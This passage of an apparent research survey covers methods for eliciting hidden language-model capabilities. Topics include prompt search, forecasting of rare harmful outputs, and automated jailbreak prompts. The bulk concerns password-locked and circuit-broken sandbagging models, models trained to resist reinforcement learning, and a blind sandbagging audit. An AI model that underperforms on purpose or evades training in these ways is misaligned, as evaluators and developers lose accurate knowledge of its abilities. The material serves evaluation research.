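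The same loop can also lower scores. Agrawal and colleagues searched for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail AIME problems without contradicting the task, and found that a few irrelevant facts about honey, rivers and dolphins cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. An evaluator who happened to use a prompt like this would record a very low score for a model that could solve most of the problems.

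### Training a model to find prompts

GEPA starts a new search for every task. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained one "investigator" model to take a description of any behaviour and write prompts that produce it.

Finding a prompt for a given response is hard, but getting a response to a given prompt is easy. The researchers therefore collected the target model's responses to many ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to do the reverse, predicting the prompt from the response. They then had it write several prompts for each desired response and trained it to prefer those that made the response more probable. This tended to produce one strategy over and over, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence. Later rounds therefore penalised prompts that earlier rounds would have written. The full objective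 rewards three things:

log p(response | prompt) + β₁ × variety of prompts + β₂ × fluency of prompts

For behaviours described in words, one model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that leads to that response.

With 25 candidate prompts per behaviour, the investigator got Llama-3.1 8B to support common misconceptions in 85% of cases and to show behaviours adapted from a manual of mental disorders in 81%. An investigator trained only to predict prompts from responses reached 82% and 76%, so the later training added just 3 and 5 percentage points. The success rates also depend on a lenient judge, another copy of Llama-3.1 8B. In one published example, the misconception is that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt is a first-person story about being bitten, and the model continues it. That shows the model can write vampire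 fiction, but it is weak evidence that the model holds a false belief.

Li and colleagues also tested 50 harmful requests that models should refuse. Their investigator succeeded on all of them with Llama-3.1 8B. The same prompts worked for at most 28% of the requests with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the investigator's first stage of training used synthetic conversations, which could not contain attacks written by real users, the rates fell to at most 8% with GPT-4o and 0% with Claude. The prompts transferred poorly, but an investigator trained against GPT-4o or Claude might have done much better.

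### Probability as a distance

Repeated sampling needs no new prompt at all. Suppose a model shows some behaviour B with probability p on a given prompt. Let P be the model's distribution over responses, and let P_B be the same distribution restricted to responses that show B. Restricting it multiplies the probability of each remaining response by 1/p, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

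D(P_B ‖ P) = Σ_{y in B} P_B(y) log₂ [P_B(y) / P(y)] = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

No other distribution that always shows B is closer to P by this measure, so the divergence is a natural distance from the default model to one that reliably shows the behaviour. If B is a single correct label, the divergence equals the loss on that label, which is the quantity that EDL adds up.

For p = 0.001 the distance is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. On average it takes 1/p = 1,000 samples to see the behaviour once. A thousand samples do not guarantee a success, because the chance of at least one is

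1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If a model produces a behaviour with probability 0.001 per sample, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The distance to a behaviour can be measured in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which puts this one about 10 bits away. Each further bit doubles the number of samples needed on average, to about a million at 20 bits and a billion at 30. A prompt that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 removes about 9 of the 10 bits.

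By this measure, almost no behaviour is infinitely far away. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any finite text unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Failing to sample a behaviour shows only that it is rarer than some limit. After n samples without a success, p is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so a thousand failures are compatible with a probability of about 0.3%.

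### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers often test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the most effective prompt in a large set is to produce a behaviour, using only a small set of the same kind. They measure the probability p for each test prompt, even if the behaviour never actually occurs, and convert it into a score:

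ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the best of n prompts:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of b. With that corrected, converting back to probabilities gives −ln p_n = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a). Since a is negative, the distance to the behaviour shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. If a is −4 and the best of 100 prompts has a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, then −ln p falls from 10 to 10/100^(1/4) = 3.16 for the best of 10,000 prompts, which is a probability of about 4%. For the best of a million prompts, the probability is about 37%. The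 distance in bits goes from 14.4 to 4.6 to 1.4, so a behaviour that looks negligible in a small test can become likely for at least one user in a large population.

Jones and colleagues tested this by asking several Claude models for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, against 34% for the line through the top ten. Underestimates are the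 more dangerous error, since they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks this assumption, and so would a search like GEPA.

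### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the score on a test is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

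pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

A model that scores higher on single attempts can score lower on pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. An untrained model solves each 10% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. On pass@1, the trained model scores 45% and the untrained model scores 10%. On pass@50, the untrained model scores over 99% and the trained model scores 50%.

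In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each answer. The trained versions did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Models trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions, did better than the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a base model's existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

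Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's catching up with the trained model. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 64% of them in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The pattern also held for programming, where random guesses almost never pass the tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because it comes from the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers on just two AIME problems.

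One objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Other work on these models argued that base models catch up with the trained models only in areas they had already learned well, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere.

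Wu and colleagues tested the long-trained models with up to 16,384 samples per question. Of 3,404 questions, the later version solved 48 that its starting model did not, and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Some of these changes must be luck, because a question with a success probability of 1/n goes unsolved in n samples about 37% of the time. But luck alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses. An earlier version kept its lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of samples tried. On hard graph-colouring problems, its single-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with the starting model's 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

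Training can produce gains even when losses outnumber them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training hides these gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one is correct, the estimated p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions, which can make the model worse at other problems. They therefore gave most weight to problems with no successes yet, where training lowers the probability of the wrong answers. The table shows pass@k in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

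| Test and model | k = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500: standard GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500: reweighted training | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025: base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025: standard GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025: reweighted training | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

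The reweighted training avoids the usual loss, which supports the explanation. The evidence for new abilities is weaker. The only large gain at k = 256 is on AIME 2025, where 10 points correspond to three of 30 problems. On two other tests, the final score was within 0.2 points of the base model's. Chen and colleagues also found that models could solve some problems after standard training that the base model had failed 256 times, but the base model could still have had up to about a 1% chance of solving such a problem on each attempt.

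Other research suggests that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its samples were correct, which puts correct answers only about 2 bits away (log₂(1/0.235)). Short training mostly affected formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

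Training can fail when complete solutions are too rare to sample, even if the model has every skill they require. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found this on synthetic tasks with three small models. A little supervised training on combining the skills produced occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then improved on them greatly. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same for chains of algebra problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows, in a simplified setting, that a reward giving accurate credit for partial progress as well as for complete solutions can teach behaviours that have almost no probability in the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, though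 some of that gain presumably came from the teacher.

Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs are likely but leaves the internal representation of arithmetic errors unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal reasoning-related features that seem to emerge during training.

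Together, these results support the claim that when reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, it mostly makes existing solutions more likely, because it has nothing to reward until a solution appears. This claim is narrower than Yue and colleagues'. It describes a tendency of common training methods on fairly small models, and the experiments with partial credit show that the tendency is not a general limit. Making an existing solution more likely can still be a large change. If training raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.001 to 0.5, the average number of attempts needed falls from a thousand to about two.

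### When nobody can recognise the right answer

If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a thousand attempts will probably include a correct answer, but someone still has to find it. Picking one at random gives a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as asking once. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

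Even a fairly good checker may accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose the probability p that a sample is correct is 1 in 1,000, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. Among a thousand samples, it will accept about ten wrong answers and one right one, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. As p falls, the checker's rate of accepting incorrect answers has to fall roughly in proportion to keep accepted answers equally reliable.

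Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical use. How well it measures practical usefulness depends on the task. A programmer can run tests on every sample, and an attacker can try each program against the target system. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that rare correct answers are valuable in such cases because repeated attempts and automatic checks can turn them into solved problems. But someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may find out that a step is wrong only after spending weeks and a lot of money on it, so pass@1 is a much better measure of the model's usefulness to that person than pass@1,000.

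### Elicitation without correct labels

Evaluators have a similar problem when a model may be better than they are, because they can't supply correct answers to score prompts or train on. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have the model label the data itself and look for a set of labels that fit together. For labels y_i on inputs x_i, they maximise

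U = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept the model has learned. Labelling every answer "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as "true".

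The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes keeps one that lowers U to avoid getting stuck. The researchers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The method matched training on correct labels at judging solutions to GSM8K problems and spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on human annotators' labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was better. The model most clearly outperformed its supervisors at guessing an author's gender from blog posts, where the method reached 80% accuracy, again matching training on correct labels, and people reached 60%. Because the method can improve a model's ability to judge solutions, it might sometimes help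 someone who has a thousand samples and no way to check them.

Searching for coherent labels can only bring out a concept that the model already finds natural for the task. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. It did no better than chance, since nothing pointed to this preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this failure, in which such methods work when the pretrained model's expectations closely approximate how the data arose. The labels alone do not show whether this condition holds, because they can be perfectly coherent and still follow the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues could tell their successes from their failure because they had the correct labels for comparison.

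## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

When an elicitation method finds no hidden ability in an ordinary model, the method may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers remove this ambiguity by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly unless some condition holds, such as a password in the prompt, and then try to restore the ability without the password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so a method that scores lower has not fully restored the ability.

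That score is also the reference for gap recovery. Recovery can exceed 100% because fine-tuning may teach the model something as well as remove the lock.

### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues train a model to imitate a strong model when the password is present and a weak one when it is absent. For prompts x from some task, the training set is

D_lock = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

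where y ∼ π(x) means that y is an answer sampled from model π. For programming problems, they proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune Deepseek-7B-Coder on GPT-4's solutions. This gives the strong model.
2. Fine-tune the much smaller Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model. This gives the weak model, which attempts the problems but does badly.
3. Return to the original Deepseek-7B-Coder and fine-tune it on the mixture above. This gives the locked model.
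4. Try to restore its performance with a separate set of problems and no password.

The password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. A wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", appears in 80% of the weak examples, so the model has to respond to the correct password and not to just any odd sentence.

| Task | Problems | Model they lock | Weak model | Good demonstrations |
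|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critique | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

In the critique task, the locked model has to find a mistake that GPT-4 put into a working program. GPT-4 also wrote an explanation of the mistake. A separate model turns the critique and the explanation into vectors, and the critique counts as correct if the two vectors are close enough. The test is rough because the researchers chose the cut-off by reading only 50 critiques.

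### Unlocking with demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. In terms of excess description length, this looks like elicitation. Multiple choice needed a few hundred examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter.

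However, the evaluator relied on more than the one demonstration. The researchers trained the model on that demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times and picked whichever number gave the best test score. Someone with only one solved problem could not make that choice. Choosing among three options probably added little to the scores, but an evaluator still needs a set of problems with known answers to tell whether the training has worked.

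The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used solutions written by Llama-7B, a weaker model that often got problems wrong, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many solutions it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Even good demonstrations can leave a shortfall. On code critique, the locked model never reached its password score when trained on the reference critiques, but came very close when trained on the strong model's own critiques. Without the password score, an evaluator could not have known that the reference critiques had left part of the ability hidden.

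Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others. After 512 examples from a single branch of mathematics, the model did as well on the other branches as if it had seen examples from all of them. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either restored both, even when each subject had its own password, although those separate locks were weaker to begin with. The model may have learned a fairly general switch between good and poor answers, in which case an evaluator would not need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself. Unlocking was just as easy when the trigger was the problem's language and notation instead of a password sentence, in a model that solved problems well in English but badly in Spanish with differently written formulas.

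All these models are now old and small. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) locked eleven models, most of them newer, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, so the basic result has held up, though even the largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier model.

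### When evaluators can only grade answers

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where evaluators can judge answers but not write them. In expert iteration, the locked model answers 640 problems, and the researchers train it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 graded answers. They also used iterated DPO, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers to the same problem.

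Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few MATH problems that there was little to reward. When the researchers locked a model to imitate a fixed random distribution over tokens, reinforcement learning could not get started. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality, here from Pythia-7B, and then switching to rewards often helped.

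*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version in which the supervisor is too weak to grade reliably. The models hide their ability in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the supervisor's grading mistakes. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's own demonstrations was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Fine-tuning first and then applying reinforcement learning worked reliably, because the demonstrations broke the habit of underperforming and so gave reinforcement learning genuine attempts to reward.

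An important condition is that the model cannot tell training from deployment. If it can, it may do well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards. An evaluator who only wants to measure the ability could record the good scores during training, but a developer who wants to use the model needs it to keep performing well after training ends.

### The Elicitation Game

A password lock trains only the model's answers. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) added a second stage, adapted from circuit-breaking, to make the ability harder to restore. Zou and colleagues had proposed circuit-breaking in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks.

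Inside a transformer, each token has a vector h that every layer reads and adds to. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain how the second stage changes these vectors. It starts from a password-locked model and retrains it so that, whenever the password is absent, the vectors in a band of middle layers point away from where they used to point. The measure is cosine similarity:

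cos(h_new, h_old) = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖)

This value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and training lowers it. Each layer in the band contributes to the change, so if it is undone at one layer, the later layers redo it. The ability is still there: when Le and colleagues built a model of this kind, its accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original model's.

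Hofstätter and colleagues then compared prompting, activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal states) and fine-tuning. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning restored performance on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested several methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Prefill" means writing the opening of the model's reply so that it commits to giving the correct answer. "Selected heads" is the paper's own method, which adjusts only certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer.

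| Method | Password-locked: base | Password-locked: instruct | Circuit-broken: base | Circuit-broken: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, low-rank adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

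Fine-tuning looks surprisingly poor here, probably because it used so little data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments and apparently did the same here, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple choice. Results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model averaged 28.2% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so one unlucky run could have suggested that the model had no hidden ability. Prefill and worked examples scored almost equally on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model prefill reached 60.8% while worked examples stayed at about the level of guessing. An evaluator who tried only worked examples could easily have missed the ability.

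To choose the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. They group heads that tend to vary together and pick those whose ties to their usual group weaken most. In Llama-3.3-70B, which they had only instructed to underperform, switching these heads off and adding a prompt raised the MMLU score with five worked examples from 20.0% to 47.1%. On the locked Mistral models, the same combination added at most 1.4 points over either kind of prompt alone. Combining methods can therefore help a lot, but gains on a model instructed to do badly may not carry over to one with a trained lock.

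### Adding a vector and setting a coordinate

Activation steering starts with a direction v. To find it, researchers take the average internal state when the model answers honestly, subtract the average when it underperforms, and scale the difference to length 1. They then add some multiple of v while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Le and colleagues argue that steering failed in *The Elicitation Game* because of how the researchers applied it. Their alternative, which they call reference-grafting, removes whatever component h has along v and writes in a fixed value t*, the average component in the honest condition:

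h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component along v was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the component reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way between these values, and then jumped. Adding 40 units to a typical locked state would only bring the component to +12, which is too low to unlock the model, while setting it to +68 does unlock the model. By this account, adding 96 units should also work on a typical state, so the earlier failure may have been partly due to adding too little.

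Across the eleven locked models, reference-grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap without changing the weights. On the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94% and 99% for the two Mistral versions but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Le and colleagues also made some code-locked models of their own, and recovered 92% to 105% on three that specialise in programming but 39% on a general-purpose one. These locks may have been easier to break than the original code lock, so the finding that only fine-tuning works on code still stands for the original code-locked model.

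The main weakness is that the honest states came from running the model with the password. Two to five pairs of honest and locked examples are enough, but a real evaluator would have none. When Le and colleagues used a reference that did not depend on the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction found on school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology, so the honest examples could come from a harmless subject. But the pairs have to come from a model that underperforms in the same way. A direction from a model that had only been told to do badly recovered almost nothing from a model locked by fine-tuning.

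Grafting fails on circuit-broken models. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, grafting widened the gap by 11%, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it. On the original circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the model's most probable answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was 35%. Multiple-choice scores can evidently exaggerate how much usable ability a method has restored.

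Tan and colleagues report that a technique called context grafting fully restores even circuit-broken models. They run the model on the password, store the information that its attention layers would pass on to later tokens, and insert this information while the model processes a question. Because a language model processes text from left to right, the stored information does not depend on the question, and inserting it reproduces the computation the model would have done with the password in the prompt. Full recovery is therefore guaranteed, and it is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't have the password. A more interesting result is that recovery hardly depended on the password's exact content, which suggests that an evaluator might not have to guess it exactly.

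### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither a password nor demonstrations. The evaluator adds a small random number to every weight,

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε ∼ N(0, σ²)

and measures the score for several values of σ. Noise normally makes a model worse. If underperformance depends on a more delicate mechanism than the ability it hides, a moderate amount of noise may disrupt the underperformance first, and the score will go up.

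Adding noise raises the scores of some models but not others. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to do badly, noise raised the MMLU score of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 56% and that of Mistral-24B from 24% to 33%, but slightly lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B. It recovered at most 3% of the gap on any of Le and colleagues' eleven password-locked models. On the circuit-broken Mistral models, it left accuracy at essentially zero, well below guessing, so the noise probably stopped them from giving valid answers. A rise in the score is hard to explain unless something was holding the model back, but because noise often fails on models with a known lock, the absence of a rise is only weak evidence that nothing was.

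### Resisting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so a model that avoided good answers during training could keep an ability hidden. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) trained models to do this and tested whether reinforcement learning could still restore the ability.

GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, shows why it might not. For each problem it samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

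A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and training reinforces none of the answers. If a model produces a good answer with probability 0.001 and each group has eight answers, about 99.2% of groups contain no good answer, and the model learns nothing from them about how to succeed.

Reinforcement learning failed to restore the performance of some models. One version of Qwen3-14B normally passed about 65% of the tests on a set of programming problems but only about 20% when a cue suggested a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not change its score with the cue, and its score without the cue stayed high. A version with a shorter period of locking training did recover, as did all the models that Jang and colleagues had only prompted to underperform on these problems. The effect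 of reinforcement learning also depended on how a model underperformed. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the accuracy of a model that tried to pick wrong answers from 25% to over 50%, but it had no effect on one that followed a fixed rule unrelated to the content of the question.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually recovered the hidden ability, but their models were imitating a weaker model that sometimes succeeded, so there were normally some successes to reward. If a model might be avoiding success, there may be none to reward, so a failed run is poor evidence that the ability is missing.

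Training on demonstrations still worked. About 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored even the strongly locked programming model to its normal level. Separate models that read its outputs could also distinguish it from models that were simply weak. Jang and colleagues regard this as encouraging but expected, because their models reason openly about underperforming and because narrow fine-tuning is easy to disrupt. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when given enough information about their training. This is much less than resisting a training run, which the researchers had to teach the models in their experiments to do.

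### Whether the locks are too shallow

Fine-tuning may succeed on locked models mainly because the locks are easy to remove. A short training run could teach a model to underperform while leaving its original ability almost untouched, and another short run could then reverse the change. Underperformance that developed throughout training might be much harder to undo.

Several results suggest that the locks are shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of their four tasks, even though those answers were no better than what the model was already producing. The effect was too small to account for their main results. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* (2026) reports that it was difficult to train sandbagging models that could withstand even weak countermeasures.

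Some locks also require the model to work out the right answer before avoiding it. Le and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model had a gap of 98 points, so it answered at most 2% of questions correctly without the password, while guessing among four options would give 25%. A model can hardly score that low unless it identifies the correct answer each time. An evaluator who saw such a score would suspect that the model knew more than it showed. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models are a better test in this respect because they imitate a weaker model.

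To check the objection directly, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that were locked from the start. Pretraining a large model this way would have cost too much, so they used transformers with 18 million parameters and a toy task. The model sees four digits and the names of some functions, such as "fn3 fn5", and applies the functions in order. The strong answers apply all 32 possible functions correctly, while the weak answers skip 16 of them. One group of models learned from the mixture of strong and weak answers from the beginning. Another first learned the task properly and was locked afterwards through fine-tuning.

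Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. In the models locked afterwards, more locking data also made the lock harder to remove. This supports the objection that fine-tuned locks are easier to remove, but the difference was modest, and the number of demonstrations remained small. It is hard to know how far these results apply to a large language model. The check also varied only the point in training at which the model learned the lock, and both groups learned a simple rule about a password.

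Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rather than password training, to make models answer badly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording so that no fixed phrase could serve as a password. Reference-grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three families of models. In a variant with free-form answers, however, the method failed in three of four runs to recover the ability while keeping the text fluent. Capabilities hidden without password training can thus be just as easy to recover, at least when the answer is a single letter.

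Greenblatt and colleagues mention another difference between locked models and ordinary ones, which would remain even with a different kind of lock. Their locked models had recently trained on many examples of strong performance, so the hidden behaviour was probably easy to elicit. An ability that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining may be less prominent and take more demonstrations to bring out. They therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary elicitation failures.

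Natural cases for comparison are scarce. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes one in which models gave slightly less detailed advice about antidepressants when the user claimed to be stressed about an upcoming bank robbery rather than an exam. Nobody had trained or told the models to do this.

For now, locked models are more useful for ruling out methods than for certifying them. If a method cannot open a shallow lock, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no hidden capabilities in an unfamiliar model. Even a method that opens every shallow lock may still fail on a deeper one. The researchers in these studies also knew which models they had locked and roughly how. The UK AI Security Institute withheld this information from its evaluators in a blind exercise.

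## A blind audit of elicitation methods

When elicitation raises an unfamiliar model's score, the model may have been hiding an ability, or it may simply have benefited from the extra help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied how well evaluators can distinguish these cases. The researchers, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into a red team that prepared the models and a blue team that judged them without knowing how they had been prepared.

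### The game and its result

The red team made five models. Two were password-locked, meaning they imitated a weaker model unless given a password. They were stand-ins for models that sandbag, or hide their ability during an evaluation. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave them features that might look suspicious. The password had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 points on at least one test, and a harmless model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

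The five tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Intercode CTF (hacking puzzles that require tools) and tic-tac-toe. The blue team also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be harmless, as a reference. The team was not allowed to compare the five models with each other or work out which public models they came from, because the exercise was meant to imitate an audit of a single unknown model.

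The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them, using up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. It received no feedback on its performance between the two phases. The table shows the team's estimate, after each phase, of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
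|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on the hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
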